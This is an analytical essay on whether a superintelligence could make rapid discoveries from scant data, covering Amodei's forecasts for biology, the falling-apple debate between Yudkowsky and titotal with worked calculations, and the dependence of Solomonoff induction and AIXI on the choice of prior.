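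Amodei doesn't think all of these limits are permanent. An AI might find a way to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals, or help improve the clinical trial system. He expects other factors to limit intelligence heavily at first and less over time, as it "routes around" them, though physical laws will remain a limit.

### Why Amodei expects fast progress in biology

Amodei, a former biologist, uses biology as his main test case. Many biologists have told him that AI can analyze their data better but can't give them more or better data. Amodei answers that they should imagine an AI that does a biologist's whole job, including designing experiments and inventing instruments. This also answers part of Kelly's essay, whose most persuasive examples are about an AI that only reads and thinks.

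Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools or techniques, such as genome sequencing and the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often, for several reasons. The same few researchers often make more than one, which suggests skill rather than random search. Successful projects are often small and unfashionable, so money doesn't seem to be the main constraint. Many of the discoveries don't depend on each other, so researchers can pursue them in parallel. Many also could have come earlier: biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the immune system of bacteria, but he says they took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes.

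The CRISPR example is less clear-cut than he makes it sound. Biologists noticed the repeated DNA sequences in 1987 but didn't show experimentally that they belong to an immune system until 2007. Much of the delay was therefore spent waiting for laboratory results, although a better thinker might well have known which experiments to do. AI has since made a similar start from existing data. Bassi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that about 950 AI agents searched a huge DNA database and found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, but nobody yet knows what it does.

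Amodei predicts from the tenfold increase that biology will make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in the same period, but very skeptical of 100 years in one. These views are consistent, even though 1,000 years of progress in ten years also averages 100 per year, because he expects a fixed delay. Laboratories can run many projects in parallel, but each project needs a certain number of experiments in sequence, so one year is too short however many laboratories there are.

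Amodei argues that more effective drugs could shorten clinical trials, which seem an obvious obstacle to this forecast. He says trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. The mRNA COVID vaccines worked very well and won approval in nine months. As a rule of thumb, testing a treatment with ten times the effect takes about a hundredth as many patients. Better thinking can therefore reduce the need for data by producing a drug whose benefit is easy to see.

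Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, still says that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years, although he now wants companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on the risks can keep up. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) agrees with much of Amodei's earlier essay but predicts slower progress, because it holds that human failings and legal constraints are bigger obstacles than he thinks. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains in capability, which is a problem for any forecast that relies on millions of copies.

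How much AI speeds up discovery also depends on which tasks it speeds up. TsviBT (2026), in *To what extents will currently-shaped AI speed up biology research?*, asks which tasks AI like today's would accelerate ten or a hundred times, and suggests that it would help only a little with conceptual understanding and the design of novel experiments. The major discoveries Amodei forecasts depend heavily on both. His forecast assumes a more capable AI than today's, so the two views are compatible, but a country of fast, knowledgeable assistants wouldn't be enough to make it come true.

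### How far away the ceiling is

In a later interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, Amodei called his idea the "diminishing returns to intelligence." He said the ceiling is extremely high in games like chess and Go, but the real world has many limiters. On some problems in biology, he doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective than 100 million geniuses. In a footnote to *Machines of Loving Grace*, he applies the same reasoning to AI that builds better AI. He thinks this will probably happen but will matter less than people imagine, because other factors will limit what the smarter systems can do.

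Some critics conclude that Amodei doesn't believe in superintelligence. This is partly a dispute about words, since his "country of geniuses" would count as a superintelligence by the usual definition, at least as a group. The substantive disagreement is over how much a mind far more intelligent than those geniuses could add.

Critics of this view rely mainly on the variation among humans. Every human brain weighs about three pounds, runs on about 20 watts and has much the same design, yet people differ enormously in what they can discover. It would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of intelligence ran out just above the best minds evolution produced under those constraints. This is a good argument against a human-level ceiling on reasoning, but it is weaker as an argument about discovery, because Einstein's results were very different before and after 1920 even though he had the same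 brain.

Critics also point out that the known laws of physics are short enough to fit on a postcard. They argue that a reasoner with enough computing power could, in principle, use these laws to calculate what any experiment would show, so experiments would only save computation.

The laws of physics don't specify the state of the world. Someone who knew them perfectly but had never encountered life on Earth wouldn't know what a dog is. The human genome has about three billion letters, or six billion bits at two bits per letter, and evolution could have produced a different one under the same laws. Biology is full of such contingent facts, and somebody has to observe them. People have already recorded many, including the genome, but we don't know how many of the facts that matter are still missing. Critics accept that a superintelligence would need some new data, but they think the amount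 humans need is a poor guide to how much. That seems reasonable, though it leaves open what a better guide would be.

They also doubt that anyone can be confident that a given bottleneck has no workaround. An AI much better at finding workarounds would presumably find some that humans have missed. But one unavoidable delay is enough to hold up a whole project. To get a cure in a month, the AI would have to find a way past every step that takes longer than a month.

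Finally, some of Amodei's limits are matters of choice. He told Douthat that an AI that didn't have to care about humans could perhaps go off to Mars and build a society of automated factories. His maximum rate is for changes that people make humanely. His essay likewise says that an aligned AI, meaning one that wants what its makers intend, would not want to break laws or harm people to get results. A hostile AI would still have to wait for cells to grow, but it wouldn't wait for regulatory approval. Forecasts about cures therefore can't be applied directly to a hostile AI.

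### Feats that look like magic

People often respond to dramatic claims about superintelligence by saying that "intelligence is not magic." In the 2025 post *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, the pseudonymous writer Expertium agrees that no mind can override the laws of physics, but argues that some humans already do things most people would have called impossible. Trevor Rainbolt can identify a country from a photo of its pavement. Stephen Wiltshire drew a nineteen-foot picture of New York after a 20-minute helicopter flight. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen has played ten people at once blindfolded. The FBI negotiator Chris Voss persuaded two armed bank robbers to surrender over the phone, and Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán ran his drug empire from prison.

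Readers raised good objections in the comments. Guzmán had suitcases of cash for bribes and a brother who ran the business outside. Bank robbers surrounded by police have strong reasons to give up. A camera can do much of what Wiltshire did. Most of the feats depend on narrow skills that took years of practice. One reader replied that an AI could have all these skills at once and could run many copies of itself. Such a system would be formidable, but most of the skills on the list have little to do with scientific discovery.

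Rainbolt is the exception, because he draws a specific conclusion from very little data. The video of his best guesses is selective, and he credits deliberate practice for much of his ability. His skill suggests that a few pixels can be enough for someone who has already studied many pictures of roads, but it is no evidence that they would be enough for anyone else.

The three positions make different assumptions about what a reasoner starts with, what it can perceive, how far computation can replace data, and what experiments are for:

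| | Little data is enough | Thinkism is a fallacy | Returns to intelligence diminish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priors | A good sense of what laws are like leaves few candidates before much data arrives. | The existing literature leaves too much undecided, however well someone reads it. | Existing knowledge hides many unmade discoveries, but some fields can't yet choose between their theories. |
| Perception | Ordinary sensory data contain far more information than people extract. | An AI has to engage with the physical world to get the right data. | Biological data are often noisy and ambiguous, and new instruments can improve them. |
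| Computation | An enormous amount of thinking can replace a lot of data. | Fast simulations still need checking against slow reality. | Millions of fast copies help a great deal, but not with chaotic systems. |
| Experiment | A few observations can decide between the surviving hypotheses. | Experiments are most of science and set its pace. | Some experiments must happen in sequence, but AI can choose them better and run many sequences at once. |

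## What three frames of a falling apple can show

Yudkowsky's example of the falling apple is simple enough to check with arithmetic. In *That Alien Message*, he writes that a Bayesian superintelligence watching the apple through a webcam would have invented general relativity by the third frame. The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics," but it would be "under direct consideration." He adds that the superintelligence might even guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

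People read this in two ways. On the weak reading, general relativity is on the superintelligence's list of candidate theories by the third frame. On the strong reading, the frames give anyone who sees them more reason to believe the theory than before. Yudkowsky's careful wording fits the weak reading better, but he needs the strong one to support the moral of his essay, that people make very poor use of their sensory data. If the theory was already on the list before the first frame, its being there by the third doesn't show how much can be learned from the frames.

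### Getting onto the list

The weak reading is trivially true for an ideal reasoner. Solomonoff induction starts with every computable hypothesis, including programs that calculate the predictions of general relativity, before it receives the first frame.

A real machine has to choose which hypotheses to examine. Yudkowsky's *Einstein's Arrogance* uses an illustrative figure of 29.3 bits for general relativity, which corresponds to picking one theory out of about 660 million. A machine that could examine only 1,000 theories would need about 19 bits of evidence to put general relativity on its list, while one that could examine all of them would need none. So the weak reading is mostly a claim about how many theories the machine can examine, and the frames matter only if they supply the missing bits.

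### What the apple's motion reveals

Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames per second and locates the apple to within about a millimeter. Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ be the distances the apple has fallen in the three frames. The acceleration is the change in speed between the two intervals:

$$a=\frac{x_1-2x_2+x_3}{(1/30\ \text{s})^2}$$

At 9.8 m/s², the apple falls about 11 millimeters farther in the second interval than in the first. The middle position counts twice, so if the three errors are independent, the error in the acceleration is

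$$\sqrt{1^2+2^2+1^2}\times 0.001\ \text{m}\times 900\ \text{s}^{-2}\approx 2.2\ \text{m/s}^2$$

The superintelligence would therefore estimate the acceleration at roughly 9.8 ± 2.2 m/s². This assumes someone has told it the frame rate and the apple's size. Without those, it would know the acceleration only in pixels per frame per frame.

If the reasoner starts out treating every acceleration up to 100 m/s² as equally likely, the three frames favor an accelerating apple over one moving at a steady speed by about 1,000 to 1, or ten bits of evidence. But they can't show that the acceleration is constant, because a parabola can fit the apple's positions in any three frames. It would take at least four frames to contradict constant acceleration.

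Newton's and Einstein's theories both predict that the apple accelerates, so they share the ten bits. Relativistic corrections at the Earth's surface are about one part in a billion, so the two predictions differ by about 0.00000001 m/s². The measurement error is some 200 million times larger, which makes the likelihood ratio between the theories 1 to within a few parts in a billion. A reasoner that thought Newton's theory a thousand times more probable than Einstein's before the first frame would still think so after the third. Which theory it favors depends on its prior, including how simple it considers each one.

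Filming more apples wouldn't help much. On average, each three-frame clip would provide about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ bits, so the webcam would have to film falling apples continuously for about 200 million years to collect one bit. Even this estimate assumes the reasoner already knows the Earth's mass and size exactly. If it doesn't, it can make Newton's theory fit the footage by assuming a very slightly different mass.

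So the strong reading fails as a comparison of general relativity with Newton's theory, at least if the apple's motion is the only evidence. The frames favor general relativity over a world where nothing accelerates, but they favor every other theory of falling just as much.

### titotal's case

In *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a long critique of the apple passage, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal takes the strong reading. On that reading, three frames of the apple should put Newtonian gravity near the top of the ranking, and one frame each of an apple and some grass should make general relativity fairly likely. Titotal acknowledges the weak reading but dismisses it on the grounds that a monkey with a typewriter could also write down the equations. That comparison isn't quite fair, because a reasoner that has written down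 and ranked a theory can, unlike the monkey, test it as soon as better data arrive.

titotal concedes that the laws of physics are short and that a first image rules out a huge number of possible worlds. If the apple turns slightly between two frames, the marks near its center move more than those near its edge, some marks disappear on one side while new ones appear on the other, and nothing outside the red patch changes. According to titotal, that is enough to guess that the patch is a solid three-dimensional object. But this early progress slows quickly, and titotal asks what frame 21 adds to the first 20.

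The answer depends on the question. For measuring the acceleration, later frames are very useful, because the apple has longer to fall:

| Frames | Length of clip | Error in acceleration | Error compared with the gap between Newton and Einstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.07 s | 2.2 m/s² | 220 million times |
| 10 | 0.30 s | 0.08 m/s² | 8 million times |
| 20 | 0.63 s | 0.014 m/s² | 1.4 million times |
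| 21 | 0.67 s | 0.012 m/s² | 1.2 million times |
| 30 | 0.97 s | 0.005 m/s² | 500,000 times |

Adding frame 21 reduces the error by about 12 percent, and a full second of video is around 450 times as precise as three frames. This ignores air resistance, which is noticeably slowing the apple by then. The extra frames are therefore more useful than titotal's rhetorical question suggests, though they are still far from precise enough to distinguish Newton's theory of gravity from Einstein's.

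### Other reasons an apple might fall

titotal's better argument is that many quite different theories predict the same fall. The camera and the apple might be in a spaceship that is accelerating. The ground might exert a constant force on everything, or pull on some hidden property that works like electric charge. Perhaps objects simply accelerate unless something stops them.

The accelerating room is especially hard to rule out. Einstein wrote that "we are not in a position to decide by experiments" between acceleration and gravity (quoted in MathPages' *Controversies Over the Equivalence Principle*). Real gravity weakens with height, but only by about 0.000003 m/s² per meter near the Earth's surface, which three frames can't show.

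Even if a reasoner that notices both explanations fit the apple has found Einstein's starting point, as a defender of Yudkowsky could argue, it lacks the evidence that made Einstein confident. That evidence was precise measurements showing that different bodies fall equally fast, which one apple can't show. With two apples in view, the webcam could still confirm that they fall at the same rate only to within about 30 percent. That would provide one or two bits, while a match to one part in 100 million would provide 27. Yudkowsky's *Einstein's Speed* says that Einstein also worked from Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism and from the conservation of energy and momentum, none of which the three frames supply.

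To explain the fall by attraction between masses, the reasoner also has to suppose that a huge object lies outside the picture. By titotal's estimate, the object has to be about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view, with its center a million to ten million times farther away. Some readers thought this was a small assumption, since any sensible reasoner would expect the world to extend beyond the edges of the image. They have a point, because under a theory of attraction, masses tend to gather into large bodies, so planets are likely without a separate assumption. But the frames still give no reason to prefer a planet to a spaceship.

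The frames also don't show how gravity depends on distance. Over one meter of height at the Earth's surface, a force that follows an inverse-square law weakens by about 3 parts in 10 million, and one that follows an inverse-cube law weakens by about 5. The webcam's error is more than 20 percent, far too large to distinguish the two. Readers replied that the inverse-square law is the natural choice in a world with three dimensions, because an influence that spreads out evenly covers an area that grows with the square of the distance. This may well be right, but it is a reason to give the inverse-square law a higher prior probability, before seeing the frames.

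### Two apples side by side

One part of the post argues that falling apples are evidence against Newtonian gravity. Newton's theory holds that all masses attract each other, yet two apples in a video fall side by side without moving toward each other.

Some of titotal's figures are wrong. Two 0.1-kilogram apples half a meter apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which accelerates each one at 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². The post's figure for this acceleration is more than ten times too small. With nothing else acting on them, the apples would touch after about 30 hours, not the five days given in the post. In ten seconds each would move 1.3 nanometers, which is about the width of a dozen hydrogen atoms, not one atom as the post claims.

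Even with the corrections, the movement would be nearly a million times too small for the webcam to detect. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze would push on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons. That is more than seven billion times as strong as the gravitational attraction between the apples. The breeze might even push the apples together, because one apple changes the flow of air around the other.

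But this also means the frames are hardly evidence against Newton. If the apples attracted each other ten billion times more strongly than they do, they would accelerate at about 0.27 m/s², and three frames still wouldn't reveal it. A theory with very weak attraction and a theory with none both predict no visible attraction between the apples. The second may have a higher prior because it is simpler, but the frames don't make it any more probable relative to the first.

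Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory in the 1790s, using lead balls of about 160 kilograms and a delicate balance in an enclosure that kept out drafts. titotal argues that nobody does an experiment like this by accident. Scientists have to isolate the effect they are looking for, and pointing a webcam at an apple doesn't do that.

General relativity is even harder to detect. Its classic tests were the bending of starlight near the Sun, by 1.75 arcseconds, and a previously unexplained shift in Mercury's orbit. The post puts the shift at 38 arcseconds per century, but the correct figure is 43, about a hundredth of a degree. A camera without a view of the sky can't record either effect.

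### The blade of grass

Yudkowsky's suggestion about the grass is even more ambitious, because it relies on a single still image. titotal agrees that a reasoner could model the blade as a thin sheet and infer that something pulls it downward. The reasoner would then get stuck, because it wouldn't know how heavy or how stiff the grass is.

The curve of a uniform blade of grass that sags under its own weight depends on the ratio of its weight to its stiffness, not on either one separately. Grass that is twice as stiff, on a planet with twice the gravity, bends into the same curve. The likelihood ratio between the two cases is exactly 1, and a sharper photograph wouldn't change it. A still image also has no time scale, so it can't show acceleration.

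titotal invites readers to study a picture of an apple and a picture of some grass, then reveals that both are computer-generated. The apple comes from an animation and the grass from a 3D graphics project, and neither program includes Newtonian gravity or general relativity. So nobody could have deduced either theory from them. A superintelligence would have to consider that it, too, was looking at a simulation, and titotal argues that people who simulate an apple would include only the simplest physics they needed.

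This shows that an image can look entirely convincing without containing the laws of the real world. But Yudkowsky specified a webcam, and a real photograph may contain traces of real optics that an animator would leave out. Readers also pointed out that a program able to draw a convincing apple is much more complicated than the laws of physics. People wrote such programs because they had seen real apples, so even a fake apple is indirect evidence of a world with real ones. Perhaps the reasoner could infer that world from the fake apple, though this would take a much longer chain of inference than reading off an acceleration.

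### Light, shadow and color

A better reply from Yudkowsky's defenders is that titotal looks for the information in the wrong place. A high-definition frame contains about 50 million bits before compression, and the apple's position accounts for very few of them. The rest of the image shows how light behaves. Shadows show where the light comes from, highlights show the apple's shape, and drops of water bend the light that passes through them.

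In 2008, Marcello, a reader of *That Alien Message*, listed what an AI might learn from a video of a falling rock. His list included the strength of gravity, the density of the air, what the rock is made of, the spectrum of the light and, from lens flares, the structure of the camera. Part of his point was that a human had come up with the list in five minutes.

Only some of these claims hold up when checked. In the first fifteenth of a second of a fall, air resistance reduces an apple's acceleration by only about 0.005 m/s², roughly 400 times less than the error in measuring that acceleration from three frames. In a clip lasting a full second, the effect of the air would be easy to see. Color is more difficult, as another reader objected, because the camera records only red, green and blue values for each pixel. If we divide the visible spectrum into 30 narrow bands, the reasoner has 30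 unknown brightnesses but only three equations, so countless different spectra fit the same three values.

A lens flare or a drop of water might get around this by acting as a crude prism and spreading the colors over several pixels. But if it spreads the visible spectrum over three pixels, each pixel covers about 100 nanometers of wavelength. The dark lines astronomers use to identify hydrogen in sunlight are less than one nanometer wide, so an image would show them only by unusual luck.

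From the way light behaves, a reasoner might guess Maxwell's equations, from those special relativity, and from that general relativity. Einstein took the last two steps. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, a physics undergraduate sketched a similar route, which starts from the simplest law of attraction between charges and the assumption that physics is the same for everyone moving at a constant velocity. Together, these suggest the laws of electromagnetism. Quantum theory then limits what sort of particle could carry a force like gravity, which helps point to general relativity. The student thought the hardest parts would be working out what the objects are made of and the values of the fundamental constants.

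The student's assumption about steady motion is compatible with both Newton's physics, in which speeds add up, and Einstein's, in which nothing travels faster than light. At the apple's speed, their predictions differ by a few parts in a billion billion. The camera also can't detect that light takes time to travel, because light crosses a three-meter room in ten billionths of a second and the interval between frames is more than three million times as long. So the reasoner would have to prefer relativity because it made the theory of light more elegant. Einstein partly did so for that reason, but he also had decades of electrical experiments to draw on.

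I don't think this rules the route out, though it shifts nearly all the work from the frames to the prior.

The undergraduate also knew what conclusion to reach. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, another critique of the apple passage, argues that a mind has to build its inferences one after another and can skip steps only by reusing knowledge from elsewhere. Someone with a physics education can connect a wet apple to Maxwell's equations much as Rainbolt can identify a country from its pavement. A mind that started with only three frames would have to find every step itself, among many others that looked just as promising.

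### More theories, and the camera itself

Other defenders think that titotal pictures the superintelligence too much like a clever physics student. A human scientist can seriously consider perhaps three or four theories at once, while an ideal reasoner considers all of them. It could call a theory "dominant" at a probability of only 1 percent, so long as every other theory had less. General relativity could then be under direct consideration at a far smaller probability than any human scientist would bother with. This is a fair defense of what Yudkowsky wrote, but it defends only the weak reading. The reasoner considers general relativity because it has the capacity to consider every theory, and the apple contributes very little.

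The existence of the images is evidence too. Somebody made a camera, so the laws of physics must allow chemistry, stable materials and creatures that build things. Most conceivable laws presumably don't, and neither does classical (pre-quantum) physics, which predicts that the electrons in an atom should spiral into the nucleus almost at once. In principle, the camera's existence could therefore be strong evidence against a purely classical world. The same argument applies to titotal's computer-generated images, because someone had to write the software.

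This reply seems to me the most interesting, because the evidence it uses is real and doesn't depend on how sharp the image is. But the evidence favors quantum theory much more clearly than it favors Einstein's gravity over Newton's. To use it, the reasoner would also have to work out which laws lead to camera builders, a vastly larger calculation than fitting a curve to three points. As a reader of Yudkowsky's essay noted, many different alien species could have made a video of a falling rock, so it would reveal little about how its makers think.

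Nobody has tested a superintelligence on three frames. In 2008, a reader proposed giving the frames to a limited, computable version of Solomonoff induction, and expected that it would produce nothing like modern physics. Yudkowsky answered that any AI worth trying this on would be deadly unless someone had already made it safe. Another reader objected to judging the AI by whether it proposed general relativity, which conflicts with quantum theory and is probably not the final theory of gravity. A good enough reasoner might leave it out and propose something better.

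Some evidence comes from much weaker software. The 2016 post *superintelligence and physical law* describes a program from the company Nutonian that tries billions of formulas on a dataset and favors simpler ones. According to the post, the program can't find Newton's laws from three frames of a falling apple. But given data on the motion of a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, it took a few hours to find the Hamiltonian, a formula for the total energy that determines how the system moves. A double pendulum moves chaotically, and its formula is much harder to guess than constant acceleration. The program succeeded because it had a long record of varied motion and a built-in preference for the kind of formula that turned out to be right.

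## Which prior beliefs let a little evidence go far

A built-in preference like the one in Nutonian's program is a prior, and the prior largely determines how much anyone can learn from a few observations.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives an example with ravens. Someone who knows nothing about ravens might treat every proportion of black ones, from 0 to 100 percent, as equally likely. After seeing 100 ravens, all black, they would be about 99 percent sure that the next one will be black. But they would still give zero probability to the hypothesis that all ravens are black, because they spread their prior evenly over infinitely many proportions, which left none for any exact one. A million more black ravens wouldn't change that. If they had instead put half of their prior on exactly 100 percent and spread out only the other half, the same 100 ravens would have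 made them 99 percent sure that all ravens are black.

Claims of discovery from very little data usually depend on the prior. Three frames of a falling apple, for example, can't distinguish Newton's gravity from Einstein's, so any preference between them must come from the prior. Under the simplicity prior, a theory needs about as many bits of evidence as it takes to write the theory down. The claim that a superintelligence could find a theory from a little data therefore implies that the theory is short in the machine's own language.

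### The same theory in two languages

Description length depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant. If *K*_U and *K*_V are the description lengths in two languages, then for every object *x*

$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c$$

where *c* depends on the two languages and not on *x*. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) uses LISP and Python as its example. Anyone can turn a Python program into a LISP program by putting a Python interpreter, written in LISP, in front of it. The shortest LISP program for *x* is therefore longer than the shortest Python program by at most the length of the interpreter.

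Andrei Kolmogorov, one of the founders of the theory, expected this constant to be small. In a 1965 passage that Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004) quote in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*, he supposes that complexities measured in reasonable languages will differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, so the complexity of *War and Peace* is practically a definite number. A difference of hundreds of bits is small for a novel that takes millions of bits even after compression, but it matters a great deal for a law of physics. If a law takes 500 bits in one language and 800 in another, its prior probability differs by a factor of 2^300, or about 10^90.

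The choice of machine matters little for long sequences. By the error bound for Solomonoff induction, an extra 300 bits of description add at most ½ × 0.693 × 300, or about 104, to the total squared error, which is negligible over a million digits. But the squared error of a single prediction can't exceed 1, so this extra error alone would allow the method to be completely wrong about each of the first 100 digits. In *Universal Learning Theory* (2011), Hutter accepts that predictions can be arbitrary for sequences shorter than a typical compiler. *LT^2C^2* (2013), which studies short sequences, calls the choice of machine "a fundamental problem" for them.

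*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) illustrates the problem with a string of zeros. In a "natural" language, the simplest continuation is more zeros. In a "gruesome" one, zeros followed by ones are simpler. Unless there is an independent reason to prefer the natural language, Solomonoff's theory gives no reason to predict another zero. Its defenders reply that all such priors eventually agree as data accumulate. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that this agreement is guaranteed for the uncomputable ideal, but two computable approximations of it may disagree forever. So defenders who rely on approximations because the ideal is uncomputable can't also use eventual agreement to dismiss the choice of language.

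The obvious remedy is to insist on a natural description language, but nobody has agreed on a reference machine for judging which languages are natural. For any string, however complicated, some machine gives it a description length of 1. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* dismisses such machines as absurdly biased, like a computer with one enormous number wired into its hardware, and suggests calling a machine natural if a standard reference machine can run its programs with a short interpreter. Choosing the most natural reference machine would be circular. In 2010 the physicist Markus Müller tried to avoid the choice by weighting all machines by how easily they simulate one another, but he found that no stable set of weights exists.

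Common sense may be enough to rule out the absurd cases, but it won't settle a difference of a few hundred bits between two sensible languages. Sterkenburg also points out that any computable method of prediction counts as an approximation to Solomonoff induction for some choice of language. Knowing that a superintelligence is "nearly an ideal Bayesian" therefore gives us very little idea of how well it would do with three frames, or with three thousand, unless we also know its prior.

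### Is Newton's or Einstein's gravity simpler?

titotal's critics and titotal disagreed about exactly this. titotal thought it obvious that Newton's theory is simpler, since it takes far fewer symbols to write down. One reader wasn't so sure, and pointed out that Einstein's equation is short too:

$$R_{\mu\nu}-\tfrac12 R\,g_{\mu\nu}+\Lambda g_{\mu\nu}=\kappa T_{\mu\nu}$$

titotal answered that the terms become very long when someone expands them. The reader suspected that this way of counting was unfair to Einstein. It treats flat space as free because people find it self-evident, but charges for every definition in the geometry of curved space. A mind that had spent many lifetimes on curved geometry might find it just as basic.

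Some invented lengths show how much depends on this.

| Language | Newton | Einstein | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat space and forces built in | 200 bits | 500 bits | 2^300 to 1 for Newton |
| Curved geometry built in | 260 bits | 240 bits | About a million to 1 for Einstein |

A good measurement of Mercury's orbit could overturn either preference, though no video of an apple could. Suppose the unexplained shift in the orbit is measured at 43 arcseconds per century, with a standard error of 2. Newton's prediction is then off by 21.5 standard errors, while Einstein's is right. If measurement errors follow a bell curve that far out, the observation provides 21.5²/2 × 1.44, or about 333 bits, of evidence for Einstein's theory over Newton's, although an undiscovered planet would still be a rival explanation. That is enough to overcome even the 300-bit handicap in the first row, so an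 unsuitable language does little harm when a decisive measurement exists. It does a great deal of harm when the data are indecisive.

The two sides ended up fairly close. titotal accepted that someone who knew everything Einstein knew could call general relativity simpler, but not someone who had only three frames. The reader agreed that the theory is much more natural after special relativity, and declined to defend the claim about three frames.

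They also disagreed about what kind of simplicity counts. titotal asked which theory would take fewer lines of code in a simulation of a falling apple, and said that a sensible programmer would use neither and just make things fall with a constant acceleration. The reader objected that this confuses a prior that favors short programs with one that favors fast ones. The simplicity prior ignores running time, whereas a speed prior penalizes slow programs as well as long ones. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff mention Leonid Levin's measure, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 300-bit program that runs for 2^40 steps scores 340, and a 320-bit program that runs for 2^10 steps scores 330. The simplicity prior favors the slower program by about a million to one, while a prior based on Levin's measure favors the faster one by about a thousand to one.

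Physicists seem to agree with the reader. They admire the theory of the strong nuclear force for its compact equations, though they are extremely hard to solve. Programmers store positions to a limited number of digits without concluding that space is discrete. But a speed prior makes sense for a reasoner that suspects it is inside a simulation, because whoever runs the simulation has to supply the computing time. A real machine also has to calculate its predictions, so it tends to use fast approximations whatever it believes about the underlying laws.

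### Bridge rules

A program needs bridge rules as well as the laws of physics to print any pixels. Bridge rules are the part of a hypothesis that links the laws of a world to what one observer's sensors record. For the apple, they have to specify that there is a camera, where it is, how it turns light into numbers, and that it is on a planet with apples.

One of titotal's readers guessed that general relativity and quantum theory together might take less than a kilobyte to write down and the bridge rules perhaps a megabyte, while the images would supply a couple of megabytes. The same reader thought a gigabyte of video of an apple falling in a forest might be enough to find our physics, and would have been surprised if it took a terabyte. Another reader worried about how much information it would take to pick out our universe from the many that string theory allows. Picking one out of 10^500,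 the number often quoted, takes about 1,700 bits, or 200 bytes, which is tiny compared with a megabyte.

A megabyte of bridge rules adds to the length of a physical hypothesis only once, while any saving from the physics recurs with every frame. Suppose a rival hypothesis contains no physics and describes each frame in 2 megabytes, as an image compressor might. The physical hypothesis starts out 1 megabyte longer but describes each frame in 1.9 megabytes. After three frames it is still 0.7 megabytes longer than its rival, so the odds against it are about 2^5,600,000 to 1. After ten frames, a third of a second of video, the two are equally probable. If physics saved only a kilobyte per frame, reaching that point would take about half a minute.

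The saving per frame is an invented figure, but the calculation suggests that long bridge rules don't by themselves require an enormous amount of data, which supports Yudkowsky's side. However, the rival hypothesis in this example is weak. A hypothesis with rough rules for light and a constant downward acceleration might save nearly as much per frame with much shorter bridge rules.

A more serious objection is that an ideal Solomonoff reasoner penalizes every bit equally, whether it belongs to the laws or to the bridge rules, and so favors the shortest total. A hypothesis with 1 kilobyte of laws and 1,000 kilobytes of bridge rules loses to one with 300 kilobytes of odd laws and 200 kilobytes of bridge rules, if both fit the data equally well. The odd laws might describe a world of flat colored patches, from which the camera's image follows almost directly. Such a hypothesis could predict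 the next frame very well but contain nothing about atoms or planets.

This objection seems right for a reasoner with a single camera, but it gets weaker as the data become more varied. A microphone, a telescope and a thermometer can all share one set of laws, even though each needs its own bridge rules. The laws of a world of colored patches would be no use for sound. An hour of recordings from many instruments could therefore reveal more about the true laws than a year of footage from one webcam.

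### Priors that keep an agent ignorant

A poor choice of language does only limited harm to an ideal predictor, because enough data eventually make up for it. But in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter prove that there can be no counterpart of the constant *c* for AIXI, an agent that also acts, because an unlucky choice of language can permanently ruin its behavior.

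Their dogmatic prior can be built around any computable policy, such as doing nothing. It puts 99 percent of its weight on the hypothesis that the world behaves normally while the agent follows this policy, but never gives any reward again once the agent departs from it. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent expects at most 0.01 from trying anything else, so it sticks to the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. Because it never departs, it sees the same data whether the world is normal or would punish departure. The likelihood ratio between the two hypotheses therefore stays at 1, and the 99 percent never changes.

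A dogmatic prior can make an AIXI agent do badly even in a simple prediction game. An agent rewarded for each correct digit may get only one in three right, which is worse than tossing a coin.

Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior" for an agent with a fixed lifetime. It scrambles the expected effects of the agent's actions so that every policy looks equally good. The construction requires every program to be longer in bits than the agent's lifetime is in steps, so that lifetime ends before the agent could learn much. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* adds a "Gödel prior" that stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all.

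AIXI, a formal definition of the ideal agent, is guaranteed to earn the highest average reward only if the language that defines its prior also sets the weights used to average over environments. Leike and Hutter prove that when another language sets the weights, AIXI's average reward can be close to the minimum. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, dependent on the choice of language.

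The theorems prove that terrible priors exist but don't show that they are common, and the paper calls the machines behind them unnatural. But requiring short interpreters doesn't clearly exclude these machines. By the paper's figures, the machine with the dogmatic prior in the example can run ordinary programs with about seven extra bits, and the translation in the other direction is also fairly short if the policy is simple.

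A Bayesian agent with a bad prior still learns to act as well as possible if it looks far enough ahead and no mistake in its environment is permanent. Extra exploration also helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. But one exploring agent that Leike and Hutter discuss has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

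### No free lunch

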